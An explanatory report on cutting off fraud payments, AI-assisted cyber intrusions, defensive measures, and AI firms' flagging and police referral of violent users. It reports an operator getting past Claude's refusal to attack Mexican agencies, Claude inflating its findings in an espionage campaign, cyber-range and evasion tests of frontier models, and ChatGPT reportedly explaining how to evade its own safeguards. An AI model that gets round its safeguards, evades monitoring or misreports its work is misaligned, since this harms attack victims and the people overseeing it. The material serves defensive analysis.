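Although one registrar had almost 40% of the addresses, it was a poor target because its customers could have bought new ones elsewhere within minutes. Banks were harder to replace. Few would accept this kind of business, and they often held back part of the revenue in case buyers complained. When the team placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse card payments to banks on a list, which investigators could update faster than sellers could open new accounts.

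#### What happened when sellers lost their banks

Visa and the owners of well-known brands soon tried something similar. Brand owners placed test orders, the card networks traced the bank that received the payment, and that bank faced fines if it kept the seller as a customer. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years and placed 429 successful orders. They looked at what each programme did after it stopped using an account, both when a brand owner had complained and when none had.

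| What the programme did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Took payment through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Took no further payment in the study | 18% | 21% |

The complaints clearly drove sellers out of their banks, but the last row barely differs. Most sellers found another bank, though they lost sales while they looked for one and could forfeit more than $1 million that the old bank was withholding.

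Counterfeit software was the exception. One large manufacturer complained about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account the programmes opened. In late 2011 programmes began to close, and a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that the trade was coming to an end. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, said in a later talk that 90% of the programmes had closed. The action against online pharmacies was less thorough. It had a significant effect, but many survived.

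Sellers adapted in ways that drove customers away. Some pharmacies began asking for identity documents to keep out investigators, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others disguised what they were selling, which risked heavier penalties. The programmes that tried alternatives to cards, including Bitcoin, had little success. When a service that attacked websites for a fee lost access to PayPal, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were also unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, according to *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017).

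These results may not carry over fully to scams. The spam trade sold things people wanted, and customers could give up if paying was difficult. A scam victim believes the payment will rescue a relative or make them rich, and the fraudster may stay on the phone to help them pay. The sellers also needed an account that worked for months, whereas a fraudster may need one for only a few hours. So the receiving accounts are now much less of a chokepoint than they were in 2010. The victim's own bank is harder to avoid because it usually holds the money.

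### Stopping the payment

Since 2020 the largest British banks have compared the name that a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warned the customer if they differ. The European Union has required a similar check in the euro area since October 2025. SurePay, which provides the Dutch version, reports that the check reduced fraud with false invoices by about four-fifths. This is the company's own figure, but such a large effect is plausible because the fraudster poses as a supplier and substitutes a different account number, and the name on that account will be wrong however well AI writes the invoice. The check does much less in a romance-baiting scam, where victims often send the money first to a cryptocurrency account in their own name.

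Since the end of October 2024, British banks have also been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before while they contact the customer or the police. The delay gives a victim time to talk to someone other than the fraudster. It helps most against scams that depend on panic, such as a cloned voice asking for bail money, and less against a patient fraudster who has prepared the victim for the bank's questions.

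Delays inconvenience many honest customers. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of every million transfers are fraudulent, and that a bank holds half of those and one in 1,000 of the honest ones. For every million transfers, it would delay about 1,000 honest payments to stop 25 fraudulent ones. Some of the honest customers would be waiting to complete a house purchase or pay their staff.

#### Making banks pay

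On 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom began requiring banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Banks may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse grossly negligent customers, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the first nine months, banks returned nearly 90% of the money lost in cases the rule covers.

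It is less clear whether the rule prevents fraud. The number of these frauds fell by 20% in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, but the rule was not in force for most of that year. In the first half of 2025 the number fell by another 8%, while the amount stolen rose by 12%, largely because of investment scams. Reimbursement helps victims whether or not it reduces fraud. Critics worry that it makes customers less careful, and banks ultimately pass the cost on to other customers through fees or subject them to stricter checks.

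The division of the cost may be the rule's most important feature. Previously, a bank that let fraudsters open accounts usually lost nothing when another bank's customer paid into them. Now it pays half, so it has more reason to look for accounts that criminals opened with false documents and for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts, sometimes without understanding why. In 2023 an international operation coordinated by Europol identified 10,759 mules and led to 1,013 arrests. These counts indicate how many accounts criminals need, but they don't measure whether closing the accounts reduces fraud, because recruiters can find new mules through social media.

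#### Sharing the duty with telecoms firms and platforms

Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. Since December 2024, Singapore has divided responsibility for losses from certain phishing scams. The bank pays if it failed in specific duties, such as sending an alert. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm did not, the telecoms firm pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The scheme excludes scams in which victims knowingly authorise the payment, so it leaves out most romance and investment fraud.

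An earlier measure in Singapore gives better evidence of an effect. In 2022 the government set up a register of organisations that may send text messages under their own name, which makes it harder to pose as a bank. Scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the country's total scam losses reached a record of about S$1.1 billion in 2024. Fraudsters could still reach people through other channels, such as messaging apps and social media, so a measure that works on one channel may barely reduce total losses.

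Australia went further in February 2025 with a law that lets the government require banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Reported scam losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024. The National Anti-Scam Centre, where government and industry have shared information since 2023, may have contributed to the fall, and so may the tighter checks that banks were introducing at the time.

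### Cryptocurrency and the money's next move

More than half of the losses that Americans report now involve cryptocurrency. These losses reached $11.3 billion in 2025, up from $9.2 billion the year before, according to CU Times' *New FBI report shows internet crimes continued to soar in 2025* (2026). Losses through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into digital coins, rose from $246 million to $389 million.

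Some of this increase probably comes from fraudsters switching away from bank transfers, which are easier to stop or reverse. But many scams use cryptocurrency because the fake investment is in cryptocurrency, so controls on bank transfers can't explain the whole increase. The British reimbursement rule may encourage the shift, since it doesn't cover money that victims first send to a cryptocurrency account they control and then send to a fraudster.

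Most victims still have to withdraw or transfer money from a bank before they can buy cryptocurrency. Their bank may see an unusually large transfer to an exchange or a series of cash withdrawals, and the exchange or kiosk operator can also ask questions. Staff can notice these warning signs without judging whether the person messaging the victim is real. But asking only whether the account belongs to the customer may miss the fraud, because a victim can truthfully say yes.

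Most cryptocurrencies also leave a public record of every transfer, which investigators can use to find people who are still paying. In 2024 the FBI began identifying victims of cryptocurrency investment scams and contacting them while the fraud was in progress. It has since notified more than 8,000 people and estimates that this reduced their losses by over $500 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on what the victims would otherwise have paid, which nobody can know. But these scams last weeks or months, and victims often make several payments, so a warning after the first can still save most of the money.

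## Cyberattacks and the stages of an intrusion

A network intrusion, like an investment scam, often lasts for days or weeks, which may leave time to stop it. A scam victim talks to the fraudster throughout, but a network's owners may learn of an intruder only from records on their own machines. On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen password to log in to a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. The portal didn't require a second proof of identity. The intruders moved through the company's systems and copied data, and on 21 February they encrypted its computers and demanded a ransom. Pharmacies across the country had trouble processing prescriptions. The head of the parent company, UnitedHealth Group, later told Congress that it had paid $22 million.

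The table sets out the attack by the stages of the kill chain, Lockheed Martin's model of an intrusion.

| Stage | At Change Healthcare | What a defender can see | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Somebody stole a password | Very little, unless the password turns up for sale | Research takes less time |
| Weaponization | A gang called ALPHV supplied the ransomware | Nothing until the code arrives | Writing and varying code takes less time and skill |
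| Delivery | The intruders logged in to the portal | A login from an unusual place or device | Phishing messages improve, but a stolen password works as before |
| Exploitation | The password made it unnecessary | Crashes, or programs starting unexpectedly | Attackers find flaws faster |
| Installation, command and control | The intruders kept their access for nine days | New accounts or programs, outgoing connections | An AI agent can replace the human operator |
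| Actions on objectives | They spread, copied data and encrypted machines | Logins between machines, large transfers, finally a ransom note | These steps can take hours instead of days |

The first two stages happen mostly outside the victim's view, so AI can shorten them a great deal without much affecting the victim's chance of detecting the attack. But AI can make detection harder indirectly. Defenders recognise a lot of malicious code and fraudulent websites because criminals reuse them, as the intruders at Lockheed Martin reused their exploit. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) points out that generative AI allows much more variation, which makes this kind of recognition less effective.

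The later stages happen on the victim's machines. AI can shorten these stages, but an agent, however capable, still has to get in, reach the data and send it out, and each of these actions can leave a log entry.

Attackers can sometimes skip a stage. A working password often makes both an exploit and malware unnecessary. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that 82% of the intrusions defenders detected in 2025 involved no malware. Attackers who can exploit an internet-facing server don't need to send a phishing email that an employee might find suspicious. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, has for several years found exploits to be the most common way in, at roughly a third of the cases where it could identify how the attacker got in. If AI uncovers many more flaws in internet-facing servers, attackers may have less need for phishing, which ordinary staff sometimes notice.

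### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign in which its model Claude had done an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to a break-in and deciding what data to take. Anthropic counted four to six of these decisions per campaign.

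Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September through activity in its own accounts. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. At peak times Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human operator could.

Few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or claimed to have discovered secret information that was actually public, so the operators had to check its results. Claude relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools, which defenders already know.

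Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical details, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders check the account or search their own logs. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to the high failure rate. They also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so the warning applies to it too, although the report also embarrassed the company.

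The figure of 80 to 90% estimates how much of the hands-on work Claude did, not how much faster or harder to detect the campaign was. If the figure were a share of the time humans would have needed, and Claude's work had taken no time, the campaign would have been five to ten times as fast as one run by humans alone. The true gain was probably smaller, since Claude's work took some time and people had to correct its mistakes.

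CSIS calls the campaign a significant development but considers another case more typical. In 2025 and 2026, a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. AI automated the reconnaissance of hundreds of servers and sped up the work on exploits, while the operator directed every stage. Claude at first refused to help, but the operator got past the refusal and was carrying out live attacks within 40 minutes. An attack like this would once have needed a team, but a lone operator has nobody to recruit or message. The police therefore lose some of the traces that are also missing when a bomber acts alone, though the nine agencies could still have seen the activity on their servers.

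### How fast intruders move and how soon defenders notice

Three companies publish the most widely quoted figures on the speed of intrusions. Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike draw on their own customers' cases, and the telecoms company Verizon combines data from many contributors.

| Measure | Definition | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Time to exploit (Mandiant) | Average time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw; negative if the attack comes first | 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22, 5 in 2023, about −7 in 2025 |
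| Breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Average time criminals take to get from the first machine to a second | 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024, 29 in 2025 |
| Hand-off time (Mandiant) | Median time from one criminal group's break-in to another group's taking over | Over 8 hours in 2022, 22 seconds in 2025 |
| Dwell time (Mandiant) | Median time from the start of an intrusion to its detection | 11 days in 2024, 14 in 2025 |
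| Patching time (Verizon, 2025 report) | Median time organisations took to fix exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks | 32 days, with almost half not fully fixed within the year |

AI can't have caused most of these changes. The time to exploit had halved before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it fell to five days in 2023, when language models were still poor at writing exploits. Hand-offs became faster largely because the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's software itself. CSIS notes that attackers start scanning for new flaws within minutes of an announcement, but Palo Alto Networks, another security company, already reported scans within 15 minutes in 2022.

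Breakout time is the measure that AI may have affected. It fell by 14%, 26% and 23% in the first three years and by 40% in 2025. CSIS reports that CrowdStrike also counted 89% more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024. But a single year of faster decline is weak evidence, and a group that uses AI for some of its work doesn't necessarily use it to move between machines.

Dwell time is harder to interpret. A ransom note counts as detection, so dwell time can fall because attackers finish sooner, even if defenders haven't improved. It can also rise because Mandiant investigates more long-running espionage. The increase from 11 to 14 days therefore doesn't show that AI has made intruders harder to notice.

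### What the AI Security Institute's network tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. AISI reported that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range called The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its builders had left a route in for models to find.

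AISI's next result came on 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It used a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

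*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen before in its cyber ranges.

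The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding, so a model could have set off many alarms and still passed. The result is therefore strong evidence of capability but provides almost no evidence about stealth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists other limits. A setup error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they effectively began inside the network, although without any passwords. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

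The test doesn't show how much time AI saves either, because no human team attacked the same network. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the time saved can't be measured by contrasting AISI's five months of building with the model's five hours, as some news coverage did. The fair comparison is between GPT-6.2 Astra and its immediate predecessor, which took almost three times as long.

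### Tests that recorded detection

AISI has also run an exercise with monitoring switched on, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Its engineers started several models with an ordinary researcher's access to a copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the real one. One model found a chain of five steps that led to other researchers' data, for under £150. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the activity, but more advanced monitoring flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other identities and unexpected network traffic.

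The exercise suggests that detection depends heavily on what the defender has installed. It also shows how AI can add traces, since an agent that makes dozens of attempts where a person would make three leaves more failures in the logs. However, AISI doesn't report a detection rate or how soon the alerts came.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra together with OpenAI and scored evasion separately from attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer simulated operations, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. The evasion score was 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. So a model can get much better at breaking in without getting better at hiding. But the evasion score rests on few tasks, since evasion was one of three areas in a set of only 22 short tasks.

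*AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly finds that AI agents can alter malicious code to get past the defences on a machine, but that they leave warning signals when defenders put them under pressure. The agents also struggled with long chains of actions after the break-in. These results are from June, and the December models are clearly better at such chains, but it is unknown whether they also leave fewer signals.

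The most useful measurement would be how long an AI intruder stays unnoticed. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The experimenters give one model five different attacker profiles, set it against an AI defender, and record the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert. They also record which of the attacker's actions triggered the alert.

In theory, fast intruders should be easier to notice. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that speed, intensity and control trade off in cyber operations, so attackers who gain one tend to lose some of the others. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, think AI can ease this trade-off, because the limits came from how much human operators could do at once. The flat evasion score supports Maschmeyer's view so far. However, an AI agent can also be patient,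 since waiting has almost no downside for it.

### Familiar methods at greater speed

Many specialists think the public debate focuses too much on autonomous attacks. CSIS argues that AI mostly makes existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. It expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because they previously lacked the staff to work on a large scale and can recognise errors in AI-written code that beginners often miss.

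Hughes and colleagues looked for AI's effects in 97,895 discussions on criminal forums from November 2022 to December 2025, all of which mentioned AI-related words. They sorted the discussions by topic with software and read more than 3,000 closely. They found that forum members were very interested in AI but that it had caused little disruption. Skilled members used chatbots to check code and look things up, much as other programmers do. Beginners got more out of ready-made scripts than out of chatbots. The clearest changes were in activities that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts and manipulating search results.

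They also found that newcomers value the company and identity they get from a forum as much as the technical knowledge. A chatbot replaces only the knowledge, so investigators who watch these forums should still see many recruits arrive. A bomb plotter, by contrast, may want only advice from a mentor.

Forums are a poor guide to some attackers, because government hackers and organised gangs don't discuss their work there and members may keep a profitable method to themselves. The study also covers a period before the latest models. Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 2026, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC saw AI-assisted attacks rise markedly beginning in September. The NCSC blamed widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

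Even so, the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two reports are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI on old, unpatched flaws and leaked passwords. More AI-assisted attacks also needn't mean more attacks overall, since some existing attackers may have adopted AI.

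The CSIS analysis, published after the announcement of Claude Mythos in April, described autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational". The December result weakens that claim as far as capability goes, but it doesn't show that criminals or spies are already running such attacks. The argument about novelty matters less for detection than it seems, because although familiar methods leave traces that defenders recognize, this helps only if they can react before the intruder has finished.

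### Whether defenders have time to react

The table applies the rule of time-based security (protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined) to four kinds of harm, using measured times where they exist.

| Harm to prevent | Time the attacker needs | Time the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| A break-in through a flaw that has a patch | 5 days (average for 2023) | 32 days to patch |
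| Spread beyond the first machine | 29 minutes | Often hours, if a person has to respond |
| Encryption at the pace of the Change Healthcare attack | 9 days | 14 days for detection alone |
| Takeover at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace | 15.4 hours | 14 days for detection alone |

The defender loses every time in this comparison, but the comparison overstates the defender's disadvantage. The figures come from different sets of incidents. Companies call Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so its statistics leave out attacks that a security team stopped within minutes. The 15.4-hour figure comes from a network where nobody tried to stop the attack.

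The last two rows show what AI could change. A company that needs a week to detect and remove an intruder would have stopped the attack on Change Healthcare with two days to spare. Against an intruder working at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace, the same company would be about six days too late. A team that needs eight hours to detect an intruder and four to react would stop the median run but not the fastest, and only if it could work at that speed at night and on weekends.

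Breakout time is already so short that, with or without AI, no human team can rely on stopping the intruder at the first machine. Defenders can let software react, make break-ins rarer, or try to lengthen the attacker's path.

### Login, patching and divided networks

The evidence is strongest for phishing-resistant login. With a hardware security key or a passkey, the user's device checks the website's address before it responds, so a person fooled by a fake page has nothing useful to give away. This protection works no matter how well AI writes the message. In a 2019 study by Google, codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones, while security keys stopped all attacks of both kinds. In July 2022, similar phishing messages reached staff at the technology companies Twilio and Cloudflare, and employees at both entered their passwords. The intruders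 got into Twilio's systems, but Cloudflare's hardware key requirement kept them out.

Such a login would probably have stopped the intruders at Change Healthcare's portal, and it would also help against AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Palo Alto Networks found that weak identity controls played a material part in almost 90% of its investigations, according to CSIS. But a better login would not protect against a flaw in the server itself, and an impostor may persuade a help desk to reset an account.

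Faster patching shortens the time an organisation is exposed to a flaw. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching can't stop attacks that come before the patch is released, and on Mandiant's latest average the first attack comes a week before. But if attacks start seven days before the patch, a company that installs it in two days is exposed for nine days, compared with 39 days for a company that takes 32. The benefit may be greater for most organisations, because they aren't among the first targets.

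The number of flaws makes it difficult to patch quickly. The Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month of autumn 2026, and a company has to test updates before installing them on important machines, because a faulty update can crash them, as one from CrowdStrike did to about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, so defenders can start with those already being exploited, but AI may increase that fraction by making exploits easier to write. If a company takes an unneeded server off the internet, it no longer has to patch that server in a hurry.

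Dividing a network into separate parts keeps an intruder in one part from reaching the others. The shipping company Maersk had an undivided network in June 2017, when malicious software called NotPetya spread through its offices worldwide within hours. Maersk could rebuild its central directory of users only because a power cut in Ghana had happened to disconnect one copy.

Each boundary also gives defenders another chance to detect an intruder. Suppose monitoring catches an intruder at one crossing in five. The chance of detection is then 20% with one boundary and 59% with four. Adding boundaries is one of the few measures that create more traces in the stages AI can't avoid. However, the evidence for it comes mostly from individual cases, and Zero Energy was compromised despite following many standard defensive practices.

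### Decoys and automated response

A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that no honest user needs. Almost anyone who touches one deserves investigation, so false alarms are rare, whereas ordinary monitoring has to pick out a few malicious events among millions of harmless ones. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues tested decoys on more than 130 professional security testers in a simulated network. The decoys slowed the testers down, and telling them that decoys might be present also affected their behaviour. AI agents that try every possible way in may be especially likely to touch a decoy, but a capable agent might also learn to recognise one. The published experiments with human attackers can't show how AI agents will respond to decoys.

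Automated response speeds up reaction, the slowest part of many defences. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the best defence. In a military scenario, the number of machines it took fell from all 16 to none. In a company scenario, it advanced at a third of its undefended speed and took 45% fewer machines. Across the defended scenarios, its success ranged from 0 to 55%.

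The defenders also tightened security on the machines, sometimes within minutes of the start, so these results don't isolate the effect of detection. A network properly secured beforehand might have done equally well without a live defender.

One comparison in the study shows why early detection isn't enough. In the company scenario, a smaller model made by Alias Robotics, where most of the research team works, detected the attacker ten times sooner than a leading model did. It then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

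On a real network, such a mistake would cut off customers or staff. Suppose software isolates any computer it finds suspicious and is wrong about one machine in 1,000 each day. A company with 10,000 computers would have ten employees unable to work every day, and in a hospital one of those machines might be monitoring a patient. Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as a result. Companies can limit the risk by automating only actions that are easy to undo, such as suspending a session until the user logs in again.

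### Pressure on ransom payments

Ransomware gangs depend on being paid, so payments are a possible chokepoint here too. The share of victims who pay fell from 85% in early 2019 to 23% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs. Reports to FinCEN show payments falling from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while the number of incidents barely changed (1,512 and 1,476). Police had disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit, between December 2023 and February 2024. Better backups probably helped as well, because a company that can restore its own files has less reason to pay.

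Change Healthcare's experience gives victims another reason to refuse to pay a ransom. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept the whole $22 million payment and disappeared. The partner who had carried out the attack still had the data, and a second gang soon demanded more money. The breach affected about 190 million people.

North Carolina and Florida go further and prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms. The British government proposed a similar ban in 2025 that would also cover operators of critical infrastructure. These bans are meant to stop gangs from attacking organisations that can't pay, but gangs often attack whoever is vulnerable and find out afterwards who the victim is. In 2024 a gang attacked Florida's health department and published its data when no ransom came. A ban can also leave a hospital with no quick way to restore its systems. There are too few bans so far to show whether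 they reduce attacks.

AI could weaken the effect of falling ransom payments by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack costs a gang $20,000 and a victim who pays a ransom pays $200,000. The gang loses money if fewer than one victim in ten pays. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the gang loses money only if fewer than one in 100 pays. Pressure on payments also has no effect on spies such as those in the 2025 campaign, who want the data and never ask for a ransom.

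## AI companies' records as a new point of detection

When a plotter asks a chatbot a question instead of a person, the police and neighbours don't see it, but the company that runs the chatbot may store the whole conversation. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) reviews five attacks and attempted attacks from 2025 and 2026 in which the attacker had used AI. It concludes that in nearly all of them, the usual methods of counter-terrorism monitoring could not have detected that use. For example, the boy who stabbed three students in Finland had used ChatGPT over six months of preparation. Varga has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his firm makes software that monitors conversations with AI, but other cases support it. Investigators learned only after the explosions what the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombers had asked chatbots.

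Companies sometimes notice earlier, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. Whether that prevents any harm depends on what they do next.

### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation on ChatGPT can reach the police:

1. ChatGPT should refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence.
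2. Automated systems search users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. They include classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into categories, and lists of known harmful material.
3. A trained employee reads each flagged conversation in context and dismisses it, acts on it or passes it on for closer review.
4. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the user from opening another. Users can appeal.
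5. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health experts help with the difficult ones.
6. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Only the last step gives the authorities any information. A refusal or ban, like those GAO's testers met, may deprive a plotter of help, but it also shows him that the company has noticed his activity.

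OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which somebody fixates on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this keeps happening, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. These alerts may be more useful than they look, because they give parents a chance to notice warning signs that a private chatbot conversation would otherwise hide.

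OpenAI does not automatically refer suicidal users to the police, out of respect for their privacy. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company admitted its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. That is a problem if preparation lasts for months, as it did in Finland. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had improved how ChatGPT recognises warning signs that build up over time.

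The police can also serve the company with a legal order. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

| Government requests to OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data other than the content of conversations | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content almost doubled, and the other two kinds of request nearly tripled. But the police must suspect somebody before they can ask, so most of these requests probably helped with investigations already open. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. The other nine may have been poorly founded or concerned people who had no account.

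### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local secondary school, and then shot herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's decision in a letter to the Canadian government. Reviewers considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not refer it to the police, because they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. Van Rootselaar also used a second account, although OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who come back. The company found that account only after the police released her name, and then shared it with the police.

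Varga reports that lawsuits against OpenAI allege that several employees recommended contacting the Canadian police and that the company's leaders decided against it. Global News describes one suit, by the family of a 12-year-old girl who was trying to lock the school library's door when Van Rootselaar shot her. In September, the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly discussed a classroom shooting with Van Rootselaar and had told her how to get around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

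Much of what went wrong followed from the requirement that a threat be "imminent." The attack was more than seven months away, so it was not imminent, but those months would have made a warning valuable. Van Rootselaar may also have had no definite plan in June. A company that waits for a date and a target will make fewer mistakes about innocent users, but it will lose most of the lead time that its records could provide.

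OpenAI has since relaxed the threshold. It still refers to imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI had begun revising its criteria several months before the letter but had apparently not re-reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old ones.

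OpenAI's reviewers had considered a referral and rejected it, so the threshold for reporting mattered more than the lack of an established channel to the authorities, which Varga blames. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a report. Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that they already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have given the police a reason to look at the guns again, or it might, like the earlier warnings, not have been enough.

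Four Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed to re-examine past cases under the new criteria. In June the government introduced a bill covering chatbots.

### The Florida arrest and the 200 referrals

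A referral from Anthropic led police in Bonita Springs, Florida, to arrest a woman who had allegedly told the company's chatbot, Claude, that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged the conversation, an employee read it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, takes these details from the local broadcaster WINK News.

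Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, but she has not been convicted. The sheriff said she admitted using Claude like a "diary". Florida's law covers threats sent or posted where another person may view them, so the outcome could depend on whether a conversation with a chatbot qualifies. Wilkins mentions no weapon or other preparation. The case shows that a flag can lead to an arrest, but nobody knows whether the arrest prevented a shooting.

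OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to its 30 October post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the post leaves out: the countries and agencies involved, how many referrals led to arrests or charges, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, and the totals for earlier quarters. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI refers about one user in a million per quarter at most. But outsiders can't tell whether the company is being careful or missing many threats without knowing how many conversations reviewers read and dismissed.

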